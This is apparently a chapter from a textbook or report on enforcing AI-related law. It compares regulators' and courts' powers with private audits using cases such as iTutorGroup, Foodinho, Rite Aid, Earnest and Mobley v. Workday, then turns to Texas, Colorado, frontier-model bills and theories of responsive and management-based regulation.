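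New York could still borrow the idea of first settling which employers are covered. Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any tool that produces a simplified score or ranking of applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. The city could then require a random sample of employers to state whether they use such a tool. If 30 of 100 said they did, the share among all employers would probably be between 21% and 40%, and the department could ask those 30 for their audits.

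## Enforcement against deployers

If one of those 30 employers used an unaudited ranking tool, New York's department could fine it without its agreement. Enforcement usually takes five steps. Somebody notices a possible breach, an authority collects evidence, and the authority or a court decides whether the organisation broke the law. If it did, the organisation may face a sanction and have to correct the breach.

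### From complaint to remedy

Authorities learn of breaches from complaints, inspections, journalists and companies' own incident reports. According to HR Dive, one woman who applied to iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, gave her real date of birth and was immediately rejected. About a day later she reapplied with identical details but a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. Her test worked because the software allegedly had a fixed age limit. If it had only taken a few points off older applicants' scores, one pair of applications would probably not have revealed the discrimination.

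Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened a case because journalists reported that a food delivery rider's account had been deactivated after he died. The rider, Sebastian Galassi, died after a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while working for Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery platform in Italy. Foodinho told the Garante that an employee had deactivated the account manually so that nobody else could use it, and that the system had sent Galassi an automatic message by mistake.

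The Garante could check for itself how Foodinho's platform worked. *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024) reports that inspectors went to the company's offices three times and had staff open the platform in front of them. They learned that Foodinho had deactivated 6,369 riders' accounts in Italy in 2022. They also learned how it scored riders. In Florence, orders delivered counted for 45% of the score, customers' ratings for 33%, work at the busiest hours for 17% and missed shifts for 5%. A private auditor would have needed Foodinho's consent to see these figures.

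| Step | What an authority or court can do | What a private auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Act on complaints and inspect without an invitation | Test from outside, or look where the company lets her |
| Evidence | Compel documents, testimony and access to systems | Ask for them |
| Finding | Decide whether the company broke the law | Report whether it met a criterion |
| Sanction | Fine the company or stop the use | Give an unfavourable opinion |
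| Remedy | Order compensation, deletion of data or a new decision | Recommend them |

Private auditors cannot compel evidence, stop the use of an AI system or make a company compensate anyone. Not every public authority has all three powers. For example, a data protection authority can fine a company and ban a practice, but a worker who wants damages generally has to go to court.

Many cases end in a settlement, in which the company accepts an order without admitting anything. Both sides avoid a trial, but no court decides whether the allegations were true.

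### When breaking the law is cheaper

A company that thinks only about money will comply with a law if the penalty it expects is larger than the cost of complying:

*p* × *F* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is the penalty and *c* is the cost of compliance. Suppose a New York bias audit costs the employer $20,000 (*c*). The city can fine employers up to $1,500 a day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but at most $500 for a first violation. Thirty days without an audit could therefore cost $500 + 29 × $1,500, or $44,000 (*F*). The employer saves money by complying only if *p* is above 20,000 ÷ 44,000, or about 45%.

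At $500 a day, a month of fines would total $15,000, so skipping the audit would be cheaper even if the employer was certain to get caught. A year of fines at the highest rate would total about $547,000, so a 4% chance of getting caught would be enough to make the audit the cheaper choice. Employers may expect a lower chance than that, because the department found one breach in two years.

Fines aren't the only cost of getting caught. With bad publicity and private lawsuits included, the condition becomes:

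*p* × (*F* + *R*) + *q* × *L* > *c*

*R* is the cost of the bad publicity, *L* is the cost of a lawsuit, and *q* is how much compliance lowers the chance of a lawsuit. Suppose bad publicity would cost the employer $200,000, and the audit would help it fix the tool, cutting the yearly chance of a $500,000 claim from 2% to 1%. The employer should then comply if *p* is above about 6%.

But *q* can also be negative. If the audit found poor ratios, and publishing them raised the chance of a claim by three percentage points, *p* would have to be above 14%. A law therefore needs stronger enforcement if it makes companies publish evidence against themselves.

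The formula ignores managers who would obey the law anyway and those who have never heard of it. It also treats *F* as a sum of money, though losing the use of a system can harm a company far more than a fine. In 2022 the US Department of Justice settled a case over Meta's housing adverts for $115,054, the most that the Fair Housing Act allowed (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025, *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*). That sum is trivial for Meta, so it must have mattered more that the company also had to stop using characteristics such as race and sex to target those adverts.

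### Four organisations that used AI

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed innocent customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. False matches were more likely at stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Rite Aid allegedly didn't ask either vendor whether anyone had tested the technology's accuracy, and it didn't track false matches once the system was in use.

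The FTC acted against Rite Aid without an AI law, relying on the general ban on unfair business practices and on a 2010 data security order that it said the company had broken. In a settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Murphy's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years* reports that the company disagreed with the allegations. Rite Aid paid no fine, according to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023), and the terms the FTC announced include no payment to customers.

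The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against job discrimination, alleged that iTutorGroup's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. It said the company had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants this way, in breach of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. iTutorGroup denied the allegations but agreed to pay the rejected applicants $365,000, an average of at most about $1,800 each (EEOC, 2023).

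iTutorGroup must also interview those applicants if it ever hires tutors in the United States again. A certifier could never order that, but the company had already stopped hiring there, so the interviews may never happen. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) describes the case as the agency's first settlement over AI discrimination in hiring. It was an easy one to start with, because a rule that rejects everyone above a certain age hardly needs statistical analysis.

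Massachusetts took action against the student lender Earnest. Until 2017, one of Earnest's scoring models took into account how often former students of the applicant's college defaulted on their loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white ones. Until 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected non-citizens without a green card. Some applicants received the wrong reason for their rejection because employees had to choose from a menu that didn't include the real one.

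According to the Attorney General, Earnest never tested its models for unequal effects. Its policy required written confirmation to its compliance officer that each new lending criterion was fair, but the officer never received one. An auditor could have found this out quickly by asking to see a confirmation. The Attorney General relied on the state's consumer protection law and the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Earnest denied breaking either law and settled for $2.5 million in July 2025. The money went to the state, and the Attorney General can decide whether to pass any of it on to borrowers.

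Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, separately found that Foodinho had processed the data of more than 35,000 riders in breach of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Until August 2023, the app tracked riders even when they had closed it. Riders who lost their accounts got an automatic message and no chance to explain themselves. The Garante fined Foodinho €5 million, banned it from processing riders' biometric data and ordered it to give riders a right to human intervention, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*. Foodinho didn't contest the order.

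The Garante had already fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021 over its use of algorithms to manage riders. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) describes those earlier breaches as similar to the later ones, so the first fine evidently wasn't enough to make the company comply. The second fine came to less than €150 per rider, and the company planned to pay a reduced amount.

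### Orders that require testing

Most of these orders make the company do some of the things that voluntary frameworks recommend:

| Company | Payment | What it had to stop | What it had to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | None | Facial recognition for surveillance, for five years | A monitoring programme for any later biometric system, and outside assessments of its information security |
| iTutorGroup | $365,000 to applicants | Asking for applicants' dates of birth | Training and a new anti-discrimination policy, monitored by the EEOC for at least five years |
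| Earnest | $2.5 million to the state | Using college default rates and rankings, and automatically rejecting people without a green card | Yearly fairness tests, an inventory of models and an oversight team |
| Foodinho | €5 million fine | Processing biometric data | Human review, and better impact assessments |

Before using such technology after the ban, Rite Aid must assess the risks in writing and test how often the system makes mistakes, as National Law Review explains. The assessment must cover harms to customers, including stigma and severe emotional distress, according to Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid over Facial Recognition*. Many company risk registers leave out such risks to people.

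Earnest's order is the most detailed. The lender must test its models for fairness every year and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also keep records of each decision for four years. Its governance programme has to reflect "applicable guidance and best practices" on managing AI risk, so a framework that is voluntary for other lenders could become a legal benchmark for Earnest.

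The order doesn't require an outside auditor, and Earnest may carry out the first compliance review itself. But Earnest must then report to the Attorney General every year for three years. Her office can ask for the raw data and recalculate the results, so Earnest would have a hard time hiding an unfavourable test.

A company can still fail to comply with an order. Rite Aid's 2010 order required it to make sure its suppliers protected personal data. The FTC later alleged that the company had carried out many of its supplier assessments orally and had no documents to back them up, even for suppliers it considered high-risk. An authority that orders a company to assess itself has to read the assessments, preferably before another problem becomes public.

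### Mobley v. Workday

All four cases were against the organisation that used the AI, but the best-known American lawsuit over hiring software is against a vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after employers that use its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes.

Discrimination law mainly covers employers, so Mobley first had to show that it could apply to a software company. The court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be its customers' "agent" because they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective age claim.

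On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let more of the case proceed. She held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs outside California, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also refused to dismiss a claim that the software picks up signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and that it tests its products rigorously (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

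More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November, Workday asked the judge to split it into individual cases and to refuse a wider class action that could include millions of applicants. A hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments, which the court hasn't yet ruled on.

Workday's main defence is that it only sells the software and didn't reject anyone itself. It argues that each employer chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the great majority of the 15,000. It also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

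This comparison supports Workday's narrow point that a rejection alone doesn't prove its AI was involved, but it doesn't show that the software is fair. People who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected everywhere, and an unfair tool could still have added to their rejections. Workday and its customers hold most of the records that could settle the question, and the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include applicants' ages.

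If the judge in the Workday case accepts that only employers make the hiring decisions, applicants may have to sue employers one at a time. Even if Workday loses, employers remain responsible for discrimination through a tool they bought. In October 2026, Connecticut explicitly barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, as Mills reports.

### The AI Act's authorities and fines

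European employers will also have to answer to the authorities that enforce the AI Act. Each EU country names market surveillance authorities, which can demand documents, inspect premises without notice and order a company to correct a system or take it out of use. Financial supervisors generally act as the market surveillance authorities for banks. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documentation that the Act requires and ask for a technical test if the documentation isn't enough.

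A rejected applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority, but the Act doesn't entitle her to compensation. To get it, she would have to sue under another law, such as an anti-discrimination law.

The Act sets these upper limits on fines:

| Breach | Highest fine for a large company | When the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| A prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover | Mostly since February 2025 |
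| A deployer's duties for a high-risk hiring tool | €15 million or 3% | From December 2027 |
| Misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | Already |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones. Each country also decides whether its authorities may fine public bodies, so a town hall could avoid a fine that a private employer would have to pay.

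An employer with a turnover of €1 billion could thus be fined up to €30 million for neglecting its duties as a deployer. But authorities have to keep fines proportionate and will rarely go near the maximum. If the employer expected a fine of €300,000, a hundredth of the maximum, and compliance cost €100,000, complying would save money only if the chance of getting caught were above one in three.

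For now, the prohibitions are the greater risk for the employer. The European Commission lists nine banned practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces, so an authority could probably already fine an employer whose video interview software is designed to detect applicants' emotions. The newest prohibition, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

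The authorities have had little time to use these powers. The penalty rules have applied since August 2025, but the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the general start of enforcement. The Foodinho case took 23 months from the first inspection to the decision. Completing a case against a deployer by early December 2026 would have been very fast, especially as many governments named their authorities late.

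Until the high-risk rules apply, data protection law is the more practical route to enforcement in Europe. In 2025, for example, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 over automated decisions on credit card applications (Clyde & Co, *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information*, 2025).

### Few cases, years later

Enforcement usually begins after the harm. Earnest stopped using college default rates in September 2017, and Massachusetts settled the case almost eight years later. By then, a borrower the model had overcharged might have paid off the loan. Rite Aid's customers waited more than three years for enforcement after the company stopped using the cameras.

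Regulators reply that one case can warn a whole industry. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell said that the Earnest settlement would "put lenders on notice". That is plausible, since other lenders can read the order and check whether they use the same variables. But a warning works only if companies think they could be next, and Foodinho broke the rules again even after being fined.

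Most companies have little reason to expect legal action over algorithmic discrimination. Chien and colleagues searched legal databases and the web for US civil actions of this kind and found just 15 by May 2025, including private lawsuits and complaints that regulators hadn't yet acted on. The search must have missed some cases, particularly quiet settlements. Still, Sellers cites a Reuters report that more than 80% of US employers use some form of AI screening, so any one of them is very unlikely to face such a case.

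Agencies are also short of people who can investigate algorithms. Chien and colleagues write that agencies struggle to get data and computing power, and to develop methods that will stand up in court. An agency can shift some of the work to the company, as with Earnest, which has to run and document its own fairness tests while the Attorney General's staff check the results. However, this helps only after an initial investigation, which the agency still has to carry out.

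Campbell's office also holds that authorities can act without waiting for special AI laws. In April 2024 it issued an advisory stating that existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws apply to algorithms as they do to anything else. The American cases support this position, since none of them relied on a law written for AI.

Enforcement priorities can change with an election, though. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of "disparate impact", in which a practice harms one group more than another without proof of intent. An explicit age limit like iTutorGroup's would remain a target, but a ranking tool that learned to mark women down probably wouldn't. Ncontracts' *State Fair Lending Enforcement Is Heating Up* (2025) reports that states are taking up enforcement that federal agencies have dropped, though Ncontracts sells compliance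 software and so benefits when lenders worry about enforcement. An applicant's protection may then depend on which state she lives in.

Private lawsuits are less exposed to such changes. The EEOC supported Mobley's argument that Workday could be an agent, as Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes, but he can continue without the agency's permission, provided he has lawyers who can keep going for years. By the March hearing, his case will have lasted about four years without a court deciding whether the software discriminated against him.

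## Laws that rely on private assurance, and how it compares with enforcement

Lawsuits like Mobley's are too slow to prevent much harm, so legislators sometimes give legal weight to checks that companies carry out themselves or pay others to do. The EU's presumption of conformity does this for providers that follow official standards. American legislators have passed or proposed laws that protect companies that follow a risk management framework, make developers obey safety rules they wrote themselves, or require developers to hire government-licensed private verifiers.

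### A defence for following a framework

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. *TRAIGA*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a defence under the Act for anyone who substantially complies with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

Under this clause of the statute, a company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and also substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised AI risk management framework. Following a framework without finding the violation gives no protection. The company doesn't need a framework if it discovers the violation through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or from somebody who believes a violation has occurred. Read literally, the clause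 could protect an employer that learns of its violation from a rejected applicant's complaint, though a court might read it more narrowly.

Suppose the employer's head office reviews its hiring and finds that a regional manager secretly set an age limit in the ranking tool. If the employer follows a recognised framework, Texas can't hold it liable under the Act, even if the limit excluded hundreds of applicants. The defence clause doesn't require the employer to compensate them. The applicants could still sue under federal age discrimination law, because the defence covers only the Texas Act.

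That Act offers applicants little else. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the office can use its power under the Act to demand documents only after receiving a complaint through its website. The complaint form is for "consumers", a term that excludes people acting in an employment context, so a rejected applicant may not be able to start an investigation.

Legislators offer defences like this to reward companies for looking for their own violations, but the reward's value depends on how likely a company thinks it is to get caught. Suppose the employer suspects one violation that it can't cure, and a review that would find it costs $20,000. Texas fines such violations $80,000 to $200,000. The review saves money only if the chance of getting caught without it is above 25% at the lowest fine, or 10% at the highest. If the law is rarely enforced, the defence is worth less than the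 review costs.

### What Colorado gave up and gained

Colorado has moved away from this approach. Its 2024 law required deployers to use reasonable care, which they could demonstrate with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the replacement drops the duty of care, the risk programme, the yearly impact assessments and the affirmative defences.

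Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and focuses on the people they affect. If a ranking tool materially influenced an applicant's rejection, the employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days and tell the applicant how to find out its name, its developer and the kinds of data it used. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and must look at the primary evidence rather than default to the tool's output.

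The employer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could become a large loophole. But the reviews needn't take a prohibitive amount of time. If the tool ranks 16,000 people too low for an interview and 5% of them ask for a review, the employer has 800 applications to reread, which takes 200 hours at fifteen minutes each.

The law also states that compliance with it is no defence to a breach of any other law. It voids contract terms that would make a vendor pay for an employer's discrimination, or an employer pay for a vendor's, with an exception for vendors whose customers misuse their tools. But only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, companies generally get 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. The legislature also budgeted little staff time for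 overseeing every hiring, lending, housing and insurance algorithm in the state. For the first year, it gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming the work needs an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days a week.

Colorado replaced a duty to look for discrimination in advance with a right to have a decision reviewed afterwards. A review helps an applicant who asks for it, but it is less likely to reveal that the tool ranks a whole group too low, because each reviewer sees only one person's case.

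### Making developers keep their own promises

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, instead requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, after amendments that brought it close to California's law, imposes a similar duty from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

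Before these laws, a developer that broke a voluntary safety promise risked mainly embarrassment, but now it may also be breaking the law. This makes the promises more credible, but it could also lead developers to make weaker ones, because they still write most of the criteria they are judged against and a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. For example, a company that commits to pausing development when a model passes a named test takes on more legal risk than one that commits to "appropriate measures".

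Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. An outside auditor could check whether a developer keeps its promises.

### Verifiers with a licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, go further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They would have the government decide what outcomes AI companies must achieve and require each company to buy oversight from a private regulator. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, but the government would license them and could withdraw a regulator's licence if the outcomes were poor.

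The non-profit Fathom promotes a similar model under the name "independent verification organisations". In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom claims that the model is advancing through bills, studies and pilots "from California to Connecticut". An early version of California's bill SB 813 would have given developers that passed such a check some legal protection in injury lawsuits.

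Verifiers compete for developers' business, which could improve their methods but could also lower their standards, because developers may prefer undemanding verifiers. The outcome depends on whether the government can tell good verification from bad. Officials could check the verification of a hiring tool by rereading a sample of rejected applications, but they might learn that a verifier had been careless about catastrophic risks only after a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. It could revoke accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards.

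### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

In late 2026, the main federal dispute over AI assurance was about who may act as a verifier. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

The bill would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed it. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed verifier would also assess whether the framework is good enough. This second check should catch a company that passes its audit by faithfully following a bad framework.

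To get a licence, a verifier would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and show that its methods are adequate. It would report at least every six months, to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't tone down the report first. If a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, the verifier would lose its licence, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This rule makes silence costly, which few private auditing arrangements do. (It might also tempt verifiers to list every conceivable weakness.)

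Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. That makes the standards easier to update, but verifiers have to make a hard judgement, because a model is acceptable under the bill if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A useful enough model could therefore pass with a higher risk than a useless one could.

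Anthropic has shown members of Congress its own draft bill, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) describe the bill's terms. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 summarises the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers.

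| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate the largest developers | Verifiers with a federal licence | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department, without a licence |
| Who sets minimum standards for evaluations | The Commerce Department | No government body |
| Who can stop a dangerous model | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
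| Size of harm that counts | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |

Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The court would decide whether to block the model without deferring to the evaluators or the Commerce Department, and would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer, users and the public.

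Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available. The draft would also override some state laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, argued that a federal regime replacing them should at least be able to evolve. Hashim calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act but says its provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research are better.

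An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill reflects proposals the company has advocated since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

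The critics are right about licensing. Anthropic's draft would let developers choose and pay their evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did, and a ban on result-based fees wouldn't change that. Licensing wouldn't fully solve the problem, because developers would still pick their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, but a verifier could lose its licence. The court's role is harder to judge. Judicial review protects developers from an official with a grudge, and courts can act quickly in emergencies. But the Commerce Department would first have to build its own detailed case, even though the danger is by definition imminent.

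Neither bill would help the rejected applicant, because both concern catastrophes and the companies that develop frontier models. An employer that only uses a ranking tool has no duties under them.

### When to regulate management

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explain in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) when it makes sense to regulate how a company manages its risks. A government can intervene at three stages. It can require companies to plan, tell them which technology or practice to use, or limit the result, such as how much they pollute.

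Setting a limit on results works well if the government can measure them. Prescribing a technology works well if companies are similar enough for the same technology to suit them all. Requiring companies to plan makes most sense when they differ a lot and results are hard to measure. Companies know their own operations better than officials do, but their interests may differ from the public's, so the government still has to check that they aren't just producing paperwork.

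A government can't wait for a track record to show that catastrophic risk from AI is low, so it has to look at how developers manage the risk. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one model release in a thousand leads to catastrophe would take about 3,000 releases without one.

Hiring fits less well because, although employers differ, their results can be measured by rereading a sample of rejected applications. A law could therefore require employers to measure wrong rejections and keep them below a set limit, with an allowance for sampling error. People would still argue about the limit and about who deserved an interview, but applicants would learn more from a limit on results than from a rule that the employer must have a policy.

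In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose a pyramid of responses for when a company doesn't meet requirements. At the base, the regulator persuades and advises. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, fines and finally the loss of the company's licence. Most cases should end near the base, because both sides know the regulator can take the licence away.

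Texas law sets out something like this pyramid, with a written notice, 60 days to cure the violation, fines, daily fines and possible suspension of a state licence. But the state can't use any of these steps unless it knows about a violation. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that regulators might become too friendly with companies. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to sue. Texas and Colorado instead leave enforcement of their AI laws to their attorneys general.

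### Do companies keep their promises?

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested when voluntary promises change conduct. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to examine which facilities improved after committing to police themselves.

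Facilities were more likely to follow through on a commitment to self-regulate when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

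The results partly support the pyramid. Close surveillance helped, but promises companies made under direct threat were less reliable. A regulator may therefore do better to keep the harshest sanctions in the background. The finding on poor compliers supports Colorado's decision not to guarantee repeat offenders a chance to cure their violations.

The study doesn't prove that surveillance caused the improvement, because regulators didn't assign it at random. But regulators usually watch troubled facilities more closely, which should make surveillance look less effective than it is. As in the ISO 14001 study, the factories also faced pollution limits and inspections, while employers that use ranking tools often face nothing comparable. If promises depend on surveillance, promises about hiring tools should be among the least reliable.

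Toffel and Short's results were more encouraging in a second study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011). They found that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that had voluntarily reported violations, and that those facilities improved their compliance and environmental performance. Self-policing can therefore save a regulator some work. But these companies had disclosed their violations to the regulator, which the Texas defence does not require of an employer.

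### Six mechanisms compared

The mechanisms differ most in the power they give to people outside the company. For the employer and its ranking tool, they compare roughly as follows:

| Mechanism | Who sees the evidence | When it acts | Who can compel the company | What follows a bad finding | What the rejected applicant gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | The provider, and authorities on request | Mostly before sale | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires the standard | The provider repairs the tool or can't rely on the standard | A criterion she might cite |
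| Risk management | The employer's managers | Before and during use | The board | Managers reduce the risk or accept it | Nothing directly |
| Internal audit | The auditor and the board | Mostly during use | The board | Managers agree to repairs | Usually nothing |
| Certification | The certifier | Before the certificate, then yearly | A customer or a law that demands the certificate | Correction, suspension or withdrawal | A complaint to the certifier |
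| External audit | The auditor, and sometimes the public | Before or during use | The client's board, or a regulator if the audit is compulsory | Recommendations and perhaps bad publicity | Perhaps some published figures |
| Enforcement | The authority or court | Usually after the harm | The authority or court | A fine, a ban or an order to change | Sometimes money or a new decision |

One mechanism can replace another where both serve the same purpose. An employer that sees a vendor's certificate may not need to inspect the vendor's procedures itself. An external auditor can reuse the internal auditor's sample after rechecking part of it. A regulator can leave routine testing to private auditors if it checks enough of their work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

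None of the private mechanisms can replace enforcement in the columns on compulsion and on what the applicant gets. An organisation may have all five, with several certificates and audits, and still owe the applicant no answer.

Enforcement can't replace a review before launch, because it comes after people have been harmed. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 200 people a year, a review before launch would halve that, and a court case takes three years. The review would cut the number of people who lose interviews before the judgment from 600 to 300. The two mechanisms are complements in this example, because a later judgment couldn't completely spare the 300 people the review protects, and the 300 who still lose interviews need a court or regulator.

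For frontier models, timing matters even more, because a fine imposed after a catastrophe can't reverse any deaths. A $1 million fine under California's law is also only a thousandth of the smallest financial loss that the federal bills count as catastrophic.

### Early help or a shield

The best case for private assurance is that governments can't examine everything themselves. Suppose 10,000 employers in a country use ranking tools and a decent audit takes 40 hours. A regulator that did all the audits would need about 235 full-time staff. If private auditors did them and the regulator repeated a random 5%, it would need about 12. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditors can supply expertise, adapt faster than governments, and examine confidential details that a company can't safely publish. Private auditors can also find a fault while it is still cheap to repair.

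The opposing argument is that assurance protects employers from the applicants it is meant to protect. In court, an employer with a framework, a certificate and a clean audit has extensive evidence that it was careful, while the applicant has only a rejection email. The dispute can then shift from whether the tool treated her unfairly to whether the company followed its procedures. The company chose most of those procedures and paid for most of the evidence. A legal defence based on assurance makes this worse, because it can defeat a valid complaint. A liability shield for verifiers, which IAPP reports was in the June draft of the federal bill, would also stop people from suing careless verifiers.

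Companies can fairly object that if everything an auditor finds can be used against them, they will audit less often and applicants will be worse off. But a law can encourage audits without excusing the harm they uncover. It could reduce the fine for an employer that finds a violation, such as a hidden age limit, reports it to the regulator and fixes it, while still letting rejected applicants bring claims. It could deny the reduction to repeat offenders, as Short and Toffel's results suggest.
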